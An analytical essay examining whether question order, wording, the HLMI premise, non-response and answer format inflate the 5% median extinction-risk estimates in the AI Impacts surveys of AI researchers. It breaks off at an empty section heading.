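# Do Question Order and Framing Inflate Extinction-Risk Estimates in Surveys of AI Researchers?

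## The AI Impacts surveys and where their extinction questions come

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks published artificial intelligence researchers when machines will match human abilities and what will happen if they do. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey's best-known result is that, in every wave with published results, the median respondent put a 5% chance on advanced AI turning out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more.

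Critics argue that the order and wording of the questions, and the premises respondents must accept, raise that number. Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, replies that it holds across several wordings and among researchers who had barely thought about the subject. Much of the dispute depends on what respondents had already read and what was in front of them when they gave their estimates.

### Who answered

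For the 2016 wave, Grace and her collaborators contacted researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The 2022 wave drew on a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences, because another survey team took the other half. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 responses (17%).

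In 2023 the team added four more venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*) and offered each participant $50. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 of the team's email addresses worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The team knew of no larger earlier survey of AI researchers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 waves, reports that 95% of respondents completed the survey in 2023 but only 73% did in 2022. The 2022 results on risk are therefore based on fewer people than the 738 who responded.

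The 2024 results have not appeared. In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that they "should be out soon". In June 2026, her AI Impacts *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed them as "coming soon". The most recent figures therefore reflect researchers' views in October 2023.

### What the questions ask

Most of the survey depends on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts tells respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks them to ignore any part of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it. Some respondents instead answer questions about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines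 could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

The 5% figure comes from the overall-impact question, whose wording has stayed the same since 2016. Respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist", then divide 100% among five outcomes to show how positive or negative they expect its overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run". Only the best and worst outcomes come with examples, which are rapid growth in human flourishing and human extinction. The published answers are as follows.

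| Outcome | 2016 mean | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 10% | 24% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 30% | 20% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 10% | 17% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

In 2016 the median for "extremely bad" was also 5%, while the median for "extremely good" was 20%, twice what it has been since. The mean for "extremely bad" rose from 9% to 14% and then fell back to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance dropped from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. A median can easily stay the same while the answers around it change, particularly if people favour round numbers.

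The 5% is the chance of a terrible result if HLMI arrives, so it isn't lowered to account for the possibility that HLMI never arrives. The question also gives extinction only as an example of the worst outcome, so a respondent could assign 5% to that outcome while thinking of something else, such as a permanent dictatorship.

AI Impacts added the direct extinction questions in 2022 to find out what people had in mind. All of them ask for the probability of the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The differences lie in the cause and the time limit:

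- The general version names "future AI advances" as the cause and sets no time limit.
- The loss-of-control version names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", also without a time limit.
- The 100-year version, new in 2023, again names "future AI advances" but adds "within the next 100 years".

None of these questions asks the respondent to assume that HLMI will exist. They also do not ask about extinction alone, since "disempowerment" includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control of their fate.

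Each respondent saw at most one of the three versions. In 2022 only a subset received one, with 149 people answering the general version and 162 the loss-of-control version. In 2023 nearly everyone who stayed to the end got one. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,321 answers to the general version, 661 to the loss-of-control version and 655 to the 100-year version. The medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the version. The overall-impact question went to every participant in 2023, and 2,704 answered it, compared with 559 in 2022.

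### How the result travelled

In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which influenced the tone of later reporting, AI Impacts wrote that the median researcher gave AI "a one in twenty chance of being extremely bad on net". It added that the answer might reflect people's misuse of small probabilities.

AI Impacts lists ten publications that cited the 2022 wave of its survey, and five of them are pieces in *The New York Times*. One, by David Wallace-Wells, was titled "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us". *The Economist* cited the survey in "How generative models could go wrong". The *Times* headline fits the data only loosely. The respondents were conference authors, academics as well as company staff, and a quarter of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. "Might" describes the median respondent's view, but it would also describe an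 answer of 1% or 60%.

### The order of the questionnaire

A framing effect occurs when people give different answers to essentially the same question because it was put differently. An order effect occurs when earlier questions change how people answer a later one. Priming means bringing an idea to mind so that it influences a later answer. Critics propose that priming causes an order effect in this survey, with questions about superhuman machines or AI risk making catastrophe easier to imagine and so raising the estimates.

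The effects of framing and order can be hard to separate. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but did not reach 50% for FAOL until 2116, even though machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues think this looks like a framing effect. They also point out that the FAOL group answered questions about automating individual occupations before the general question, so order may have contributed.

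Besides priming, an earlier question can also affect a later answer because someone who has already written 5% may write it again a few pages later to be consistent.

For the 2016 wave, the order is on record in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. The welcome page describes a study of progress in AI and makes no mention of danger. Seven numbered parts follow:

1. The timing of HLMI. Another set of questions under the same number covers the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then of all occupations.
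2. The "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could speed up its own improvement. Respondents assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that technological progress then becomes, say, ten times faster, or that machines become "vastly better than humans at all professions", within two years and within thirty. A further question asks whether an argument for such a feedback loop is broadly correct.
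3. The overall-impact question.
4. How much AI progress depends on inputs such as funding, hardware and researchers' effort. Two other sets share this number. One concerns progress in the respondent's own area; the other asks about disagreement with colleagues and whether public worries about AI stem from misunderstanding.
5. The narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each respondent received four out of 32.
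6. An argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system with slightly wrong goals could produce terrible results, with questions on how important and how hard the problem is. The alternative set asks how much society should prioritize AI safety research.
7. The respondent's background, including how much thought he or she had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

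Repeated numbers presumably mark places where the software split respondents between alternative sets of questions. The printout shows only part of that logic, including, for instance, which respondents would see the optional comment boxes, but not how the software assigned the main blocks.

Even so, the question order rules out some influences on the estimate. The phrase "human extinction" appears only once in the 2016 questionnaire, as the example given for the worst outcome in part 3. Respondents saw Russell's argument and the questions on safety research later, so neither can have raised that year's 5% figure. The list of tasks that AI could not yet do in 2016 also came later, so it cannot have lowered the figure.

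The intelligence explosion questions are more likely to have primed respondents, because they came immediately before the question of whether HLMI would be good or bad. Not everyone received all of them. Grace and colleagues' counts show that 213 of the 352 respondents in 2016 estimated the probability that machines vastly better than humans would exist within two years of HLMI. So about three in five had just been thinking about superhuman machines when they reached the good-or-bad question.

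AI Impacts' questionnaire for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) kept this arrangement at least as far as the task list. The parts carry the same numbers, and the overall-impact question is again third, after the intelligence explosion and before the inputs to progress. However, AI Impacts warns that the document, an export from the survey software, does not preserve the page divisions or the routes that respondents took, so it does not show where the two new direct extinction questions appeared for the people who received them. AI Impacts introduced those questions to clarify what participants had meant by "extremely bad", which suggests, but does not prove, that they came after the overall-impact question.

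In 2023 AI Impacts changed "the order and flow of the questions". The overall-impact question still came early, but what came just before it changed. AI Impacts places it on the third page of questions, the first page to mention human extinction. About half of the respondents (1,345 people) first rated how much concern each of eleven AI-related scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The other half reached the overall-impact question without having seen the scenarios. Because the software assigned people to the two groups at random, comparing their answers is a fair test of whether seeing the scenarios made a difference.

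Most of the eleven scenarios fit Grace's description of them as everyday risks, such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control. But the list also includes AI that helps dangerous groups make engineered viruses, a powerful system whose badly set goals cause a catastrophe, and systems with the wrong goals that grow very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions. A respondent who had just rated these already had catastrophe in mind, even if the word "extinction" had yet to appear.

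In the same wave, respondents saw far fewer of the intelligence explosion questions than before. Each person who reached that topic received one of its three questions, and 282 of the 2,778 respondents, about one in ten, estimated the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans.

The direct extinction question came at the end of the 2023 survey. By then every respondent had answered the overall-impact question, which the software did not let anyone skip, and which asked them to assign a number to an outcome with "human extinction" as its example. If "at the end" means after all the other questions about AI, they had also answered the questions about narrow tasks, and roughly half of them had read Russell's argument.

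## What the critics say and how the survey's authors answer

People who distrust the 5% figure have made several different complaints about it, often in the same breath. Four of them bear on whether the figure is too high:

- Earlier questions prime respondents to think of catastrophe.
- The wording of the extinction questions suggests a threat.
- The overall-impact question makes respondents assume that HLMI will exist.
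- The subject drives sceptical researchers away and leaves the worried ones to answer.

Named researchers have criticised the wording and the HLMI premise, and Grace has answered the complaint about missing sceptics at length. No named critic appears to have argued in print that the order of the questions raises the estimates, so anyone assessing the priming claim has to work out the argument from the questionnaire.

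### The case for priming

The 2022 survey, like the 2016 one, began with questions about timing (AI Impacts, 2022). Some respondents had to say how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that machines could do the work. This format implies that such machines will eventually arrive. Respondents who thought they never would had to write "never" in a space meant for a number of years, and Grace and colleagues needed a rule for handling those answers.

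Some respondents then received the intelligence explosion questions, which meant they had to assume a little more at each step towards the overall-impact question. A respondent with no prior opinion about HLMI could have spent several minutes imagining machines that outperform people at everything, and a bad outcome is one of the easier things to imagine next.

This argument doesn't depend on loaded wording or bad faith, but it is weak on the direction of the effect. Thinking about vastly superior machines could make spectacular benefits as easy to picture as extinction. Because the overall-impact answers must add up to 100%, any extra probability respondents give the best outcome must be taken from the others.

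### Wording and the HLMI premise

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 invitation after reading the questions and explained why in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He liked some of the questions but thought many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that the survey focused on "How much should we worry?" rather than on careful risk analysis. He also objected to the HLMI premise, which not every AI researcher accepts, and argued that almost any answer to a question built on it could support alarming conclusions.

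The 5% figure assumes that HLMI will exist. Someone who gives HLMI a 60% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of turning out extremely badly if it does, puts the combined chance at only 3%. The direct extinction questions drop this premise, and their medians were no lower, which is a fair but incomplete answer to Dietterich. The people answering those questions had already accepted the premise earlier in the survey, so priming could have influenced their answers.

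Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and left unclear what the hypothetical AI could do and when. He is only partly right, because the survey defines HLMI, and two of the three direct extinction questions add either a more specific cause or a deadline. However, half of those who answered one of these questions in 2023 got the general version, which has neither. Van Erven's larger worry was that vague talk of extinction draws attention away from more urgent harms. That could be true even if every respondent had reported their beliefs accurately.

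In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. The University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, using agree-or-disagree statements and an open question about what worried them most. They argue that the AI Impacts survey treats respondents as experts with privileged access to the future. They think its "probabilistic, predictive and expert framing" shows little about how uncertain or divided researchers are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

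The complaint about uncertainty and division seems overstated. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, and Grace and colleagues emphasize the disagreement among respondents. About half also rated the eleven scenarios and could add another, so the survey left some room for other concerns. The objection applies more to how people use the results, since a single median hides most of the spread in the answers.

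Some critics connect the wording to money. AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both associated with effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk from AI seriously. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. Neither argument about motives shows how much a particular question changes the answers. The Scientific American headline uses the word "Exaggerates", but none of the critics quoted in the article estimated the size of the effect.

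### Grace's defence and her concessions

Grace thinks the public should know whether the people who build AI share the concern about extinction. Many have assumed or said that nobody in the field does, which would be a strong reason for reassurance if true. She told Scientific American that the subject deserves "at least one survey", though not at the exclusion of all other subjects.

Grace also argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already betting on guesses about benefits and harms, and she would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She calls the survey's numbers "rough estimates" and says they should often lead to more dedicated analysis. Dietterich also wants such analysis. He doubts that most respondents did any before answering,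 and Grace doesn't claim that they did.

The argument about reassurance depends more than Grace allows on whether the questionnaire primed respondents. A rough number is enough to show that researchers are worried, provided they were already worried before taking the survey. If the questionnaire produced some of that worry, the survey is weaker evidence against the assumption that the field was unconcerned.

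On framing, Grace replies that the team asked similar questions in several ways to find out whether the wording mattered. Earlier waves had shown that it did for some topics, so she and her colleagues kept the different versions and reported the differences. This is good practice, but it can only detect effects that differ between versions. Every version of the extinction question mentions extinction and comes after other questions about advanced AI, so comparing them can't show whether those shared features affect the answers.

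Grace accepts that experts' forecasts are inconsistent across framings, and that their answers vary so widely that most of them must be quite far off. She also accepts that some non-response bias probably remains, and suggests that the team could measure it by paying some people much more than $50 to respond.

Grace's most important concession is about what respondents meant. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, she took the answers to the new direct questions as a sign that people who chose "extremely bad" had not just been "catastrophizing merely disastrous AI outcomes". She is more cautious in the later AI Impacts FAQ. She says that some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about other things. She sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small share of the probability, and says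 it can be misleading to simplify the result to "risk of extinction". Headlines in January 2024 simplified it this way when they gave AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity.

She does not think any of this affects the finding that researchers are concerned about extinction "or similar". The two positions are compatible, but that depends heavily on the words "or similar".

### Did the sceptics stay away?

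If researchers who think the risk is negligible refuse to take part, or leave when they see the questions, the median estimate among those who remain will be too high. This non-response bias could arise when researchers read the invitation, open the survey, or are partway through it.

Dropout partway through the survey is the easiest loss to check. Grace and colleagues report that, in 2023, 2,650 of the 2,778 people who answered at least one question finished. According to AI Impacts, "finished" appears to mean that they saw the last question. Grace works out a worst case in which the missing 5% were the people least concerned about AI. If the 5 least concerned of every 100 people are missing, the true median, the 50th person from the bottom, is the 45th of the 95 who remain, at about the 47th percentile of the recorded answers. The extinction estimate there is still 5%. Grace also allows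 for another 5% skipping the direct extinction question, which moves the true median for that question to about the 45th percentile, where the estimate is also 5%.

The same calculation gives a very different result for 2022, when only 536 of 738 respondents finished the survey. Where the published counts allow it, the table uses the number of people who answered each question.

| Wave and measure | Started | Remained | True median in the worst case |
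|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, answered the overall-impact question | 2,778 | 2,704 | 49th percentile |
| 2023, answered a direct extinction question | 2,778 | 2,637 | 47th percentile |
| 2022, answered the overall-impact question | 738 | 559 | 34th percentile |
| 2022, finished the survey | 738 | 536 | 31st percentile |

A quarter of the 2022 respondents gave the extremely bad outcome no chance, so the answer at the 34th percentile is between zero and 5%. Grace's defence is therefore much weaker for that wave. People abandon surveys for many ordinary reasons, and the worst case is a limit, not an estimate. But drop-out might help explain why a larger share of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance in 2022 than a year later, when far fewer people dropped out. To account for the whole difference, nearly all the people who dropped out in 2022 would have had to give less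 than 10%.

Another complaint about the 2022 figures was that they came from too few people. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* cited the 149 and 162 answers to the direct extinction questions, and repeated the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's observation that only 81 people had put the probability at 10% or more. Grace correctly answers that the software chose at random who saw which question, so the small groups don't show that everyone else refused to answer. In a random group of 162, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which makes the result imprecise but doesn't push it up. However, random assignment doesn't correct for the loss of people who had already left the survey.

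More people opened the survey and answered nothing than dropped out. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened it (15%) answered nothing. Dietterich may have been one of them, unless he read the questions elsewhere. These people could get no further than the page with the overall-impact question, and Grace thinks many left before reaching it. If all 492 are added to the worst case for that question, the median falls just below 5%. This would require at least 87% of all the missing people to have given less than 5%, compared with 42% of those who answered.

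More than 15,000 people with working addresses never opened the survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but it named some of the team and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could have guessed that risk would come up. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and saw no systematic difference in response. She describes this as an attempt to get more replies, not a careful experiment.

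So many of the invited researchers didn't respond that a worst-case calculation is uninformative, but we can estimate how strong response bias would have to be to change the result. Grace argues that "massive bias" is unlikely, but a smaller bias could shift the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest (response rates of about 17% and 13%), then only about half of those invited would hold it, and any stronger bias would put the true median below 5%. Bringing the median down to zero would require a ratio of at least 1.8.

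There is little direct evidence on how many people refuse because of their opinions. In 2024 Grace invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. She suggests that something like 10% of non-respondents might have such motives, though she thinks that unlikely, and says the effect would be small. Her guess about the effect holds up for the 2023 survey. If a tenth of the non-respondents had refused because they saw little risk, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 53%, and the median would not change.

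Grace and colleagues also compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents using public information. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. This supports a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who told Scientific American that junior people were more likely to reply. She had ignored her own invitation because she doesn't generally answer such requests from strangers. The imbalance seems to have had little effect on the estimates, however. Industry and academic respondents had the same median, and 59% of the highly cited researchers gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, slightly more than in the whole sample. The share fell below half, to 48%, only among those with 20 or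 more years in their field.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started their survey. Grace puts it at 4%, which matches the number of responses they analysed. Both figures are well below 15%, and O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment. A low response rate leaves more room for bias, though it doesn't show that a sample is biased.

Grace's best evidence against self-selection comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. The 2023 survey asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median for the direct extinction questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Among those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal", it was 9%. People who have barely thought about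 a topic are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it, so worried enthusiasts can't explain the 5% median. The result is less informative about people who skipped the survey because they found the subject silly.

The median of 5% among the respondents who had thought least about AI risk does not answer the charge of priming. These respondents read the same questionnaire as the others and had the fewest settled opinions. If earlier questions can influence someone's estimate, they should influence this group most easily, and one would expect a median of 5% from it with or without priming.

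## Whether wording and answer format change the extinction estimates

The 2023 survey's software assigned the three direct extinction questions at random, so any large difference between the answers comes from the wording.

| 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact: "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General: AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
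| Loss of control: inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year: AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues call the answers to the direct questions "mostly consistent" and note that they are close to the overall-impact answers. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace calls the finding of at least 5% "robust across question variants".

That description is fair for the medians alone, but because people favour round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move the median a long way. In the general version, about 40 more answers of 10% or above, out of 1,321, would have raised the median from 5% to 10%. In the loss-of-control version, about ten fewer such answers would have lowered the median below 10%. The median doubled between the two versions, but the share of people who answered 10% or more rose by only about four percentage points.

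The overall-impact question and the general version both have a median of 5%, but their means are 9% and 16.2%, respectively. A minority of very high answers pulls the means up, so they don't describe a typical respondent. The spread of answers is more informative. In the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points in the general version and 29 in the loss-of-control version, so the loss-of-control wording mostly affected people who were already giving fairly high numbers.

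### Naming a cause

The loss-of-control version drew higher answers than the general one, by 3.2 points on the mean, even though it covers fewer routes to extinction. The general version includes loss of control as well as other routes, such as someone using AI to design a weapon, so its answers should have been higher. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance alone would rarely produce it. The 2022 means differed in the same direction (20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for the general version), although those groups were much smaller. No respondent saw both versions, so the inconsistency is between the groups' answers rather than within any one person's.

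Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains how this can happen. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, as opposed to B, is

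s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. Breaking a broad description into named parts tends to increase its total support, because each name reminds people of something they had overlooked or makes it more vivid. A description that names a cause can even gain more support than a vaguer one that includes it. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had already seen this among professional forecasters in 1982. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave a higher probability to the same event combined with a Soviet invasion of Poland.

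We can't tell from the theory which of the two AI answers is wrong. The phrase "inability to control" may push estimates too high by bringing to mind a familiar story that seems more likely than it is because it is easy to imagine. Or the general wording, "future AI advances", may leave estimates too low because people who read it don't think of any particular route to extinction and so give a small number. In that case, naming the cause adds a consideration they would have accepted anyway.

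The pattern weakens one of Grace's arguments. She reasons in the FAQ that if people give at least 5% to a more specific version of the risk, the group must give at least 5% to the risk from all causes. That would follow if the answers were coherent, but they aren't, so the loss-of-control answers can't set a minimum for the general risk. Her conclusion about the median still holds, because the median for the general version reached 5% by itself.

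Estimates were lower with a time limit, as expected. The share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, and the mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, though the drop in the mean is small enough to be due to chance. Taken at face value, the two means place almost nine-tenths of the risk within the next century. Respondents may believe that, since their combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

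### Removing the HLMI premise

Dropping the HLMI premise, which Dietterich objected to, should have lowered most people's answers. The exceptions are people who see less capable AI as the greater danger or who don't consider disempowerment extremely bad. Yet the direct questions, which left it out, had higher means, and their medians were no lower.

However, the answer format changed along with the premise. The overall-impact question requires five numbers that add up to 100%, while the direct questions require only one. Support theory predicts lower estimates of catastrophe from the first format, because that format names four alternatives. Suppose an extremely bad outcome has support of 1 and everything else, left undescribed, has support of 5. The judged probability of the extremely bad outcome is then 1/6, or 17%. If naming the four milder outcomes doubles their combined support to 10,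 the probability falls to 1/11, or 9%. I chose these numbers to resemble the survey's means, so they show only that format could account for the whole gap.

Every five-part question in the survey included the premise and no direct question did, so a larger effect of the format could be masking an effect of the premise. But the median can be 5% even when the question itself doesn't ask respondents to assume HLMI.

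### Asking for years or for probabilities

The questions about timing give the clearest evidence that format affects AI researchers' answers. Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until an event reaches each of three set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities format). The other half estimated how likely the event is within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI (the fixed-years format). Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves.

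The average curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years when respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, but in 34 years when they were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. Both groups had read the same definition of HLMI, and earlier waves had shown an effect in the same direction. The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year fall in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, from 37 years to 24, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

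So answer format can affect technically trained people's estimates too. Those who gave probabilities directly thought HLMI less likely by a given date than the other group's answers implied. The extinction questions also ask for probabilities directly, and this result offers no reason to think that this format inflates the answers. Format may affect estimates of a rare catastrophe differently from estimates of a milestone that most people expect, though, and the survey did not try a second answer format on the direct extinction questions.

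Another randomized comparison found no effect. The survey asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research and gave four examples, including work on long-term existential risks. Half of the 2023 respondents saw a fifth example, about detecting and reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations (d = -0.03, p = 0.56). With 1,329 people answering, an effect much larger than 0.1 standard deviations would probably have shown up. However, the change was mild, and people may find it easier to choose consistently among five labelled options, such as "more" and "much more", than to put a number on the chance of extinction.

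### Percentages or odds

Research on the general public found a much larger effect of answer format. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison. The graduates' median estimates, when they answered in percentages, were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

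In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people the odds of some rare events, including death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, and had them write their own estimates in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, according to the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). Grace and colleagues describe this as a drop in estimates of risk from AI, but both figures are for extinction from any cause.

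Nobody knows how far the result applies to AI researchers. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts, who mostly had views on these risks already, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. For the AI Impacts survey, a tenfold drop would turn 5% into 0.5%.

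Many AI researchers also lack the settled opinions the employee was counting on. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

Grace gives four reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ for doubting that the 5% stands for something tiny:

- A person who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%. It is hard to see how that person would arrive at 5%.
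- Many respondents gave far more than 5%. If 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% or 50% would mean.
- To her knowledge, researchers had observed the effect only once, and it is so extreme that she would want to see it again. Even if it is real, the answers in odds may be no more reliable than the percentages.
- If examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI should give lower numbers, since they would have come across such examples by now. They give similar or higher ones.

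The first reason is a good argument against the idea that people are rounding. Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for much smaller numbers, but lowering those answers would not change the median. The reason is weaker against anchoring, in which the numbers people see influence the estimate itself. The college graduates' median moved from 5% to 1 in 15 million, so a group can make the leap that seems implausible for a person who is only rounding.

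Her point about the higher answers is stronger. In 2023, 47% of respondents who saw the general version of the question answered at least 10%. For the true median to be negligible, the answer format would have to have inflated most of these answers too, including those from people who meant to express serious alarm.

The evidence from people who had thought more about the subject is suggestive at best. Their median was higher on the direct questions (9%, against 5% for those who had thought little), but both groups had a median of 5% on the overall-impact question. Grace and colleagues point out that worry may lead people to think about the subject, in which case the higher estimate came before the thinking. These respondents also answered in percentages, like everyone else, so their answers can't show what they would have said in odds.

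Critics of the odds result argue that the examples may have anchored people too low. After reading that lightning kills one person in 300,000, someone who thinks extinction is much rarer than a lightning death will put a far bigger number after "1 in". The superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1%, about 150,000 times higher than the graduates' answer in odds. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, so people can still give answers below 1% in a percentage format.

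The follow-up survey changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them mattered. One commenter on the institute's announcement proposed testing this by showing some people rare events expressed as percentages and others common events expressed as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. Another commenter expected odds to lower the answers even with few examples, because people usually see odds in contexts like lotteries.

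In a reply to the 2025 forum post, one of the institute's researchers called the result a problem of measuring low probabilities, not of framing in the usual sense of how a question is phrased. The researcher added that the institute was including tests of both in its new expert panel. The distinction matters for the AI Impacts survey because all four of its questions ask for percentages. Agreement between the answers is therefore evidence about phrasing, but not about what the same people would have answered in odds.

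### Comparisons with other surveys

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about the same five outcomes as the 2016 AI Impacts survey. They invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%, lower than in the 2016 survey, while the median for "extremely good" was 20%, the same as in 2016.

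The outcome labels match, so the phrase "human extinction" can't explain the difference, but the definition of HLMI might. Zhang and colleagues used a less demanding definition, which required machines to outdo the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Such machines may seem less dangerous than ones that beat everyone at everything. The rest of the questionnaire and the year also differed. A change in opinion is a less convincing explanation, since the median would have had to fall from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019 and return to 5% by 2022. However, 2% and 5% are both popular round answers, so a fairly small shift in opinion could move the median from one to the other. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to treat 5% as a fixed property of the field.

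O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for a probability. They sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand, assigning each to up to three categories. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. The team presents this as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive. Including alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) would raise the existential-risk share to at most 8.4%.

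These figures are compatible with a median of 5%, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Similarly, when the AI Impacts respondents rated the eleven scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario. The open question does show that extinction is rarely the first thing AI researchers bring up.

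The respondents also differed. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers on a preprint server, including social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who use it. The results cover only about 4% of those invited, and these respondents may have been unusually interested in the social questions the survey emphasized.

In their survey, 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Of all respondents, 24% disagreed that it was inevitable. People with such doubts have to put them aside to accept the HLMI premise of the overall-impact question, so part of that question's 5% median may come from researchers who would be unlikely to mention the danger unprompted.

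## Whether earlier questions change the extinction estimates

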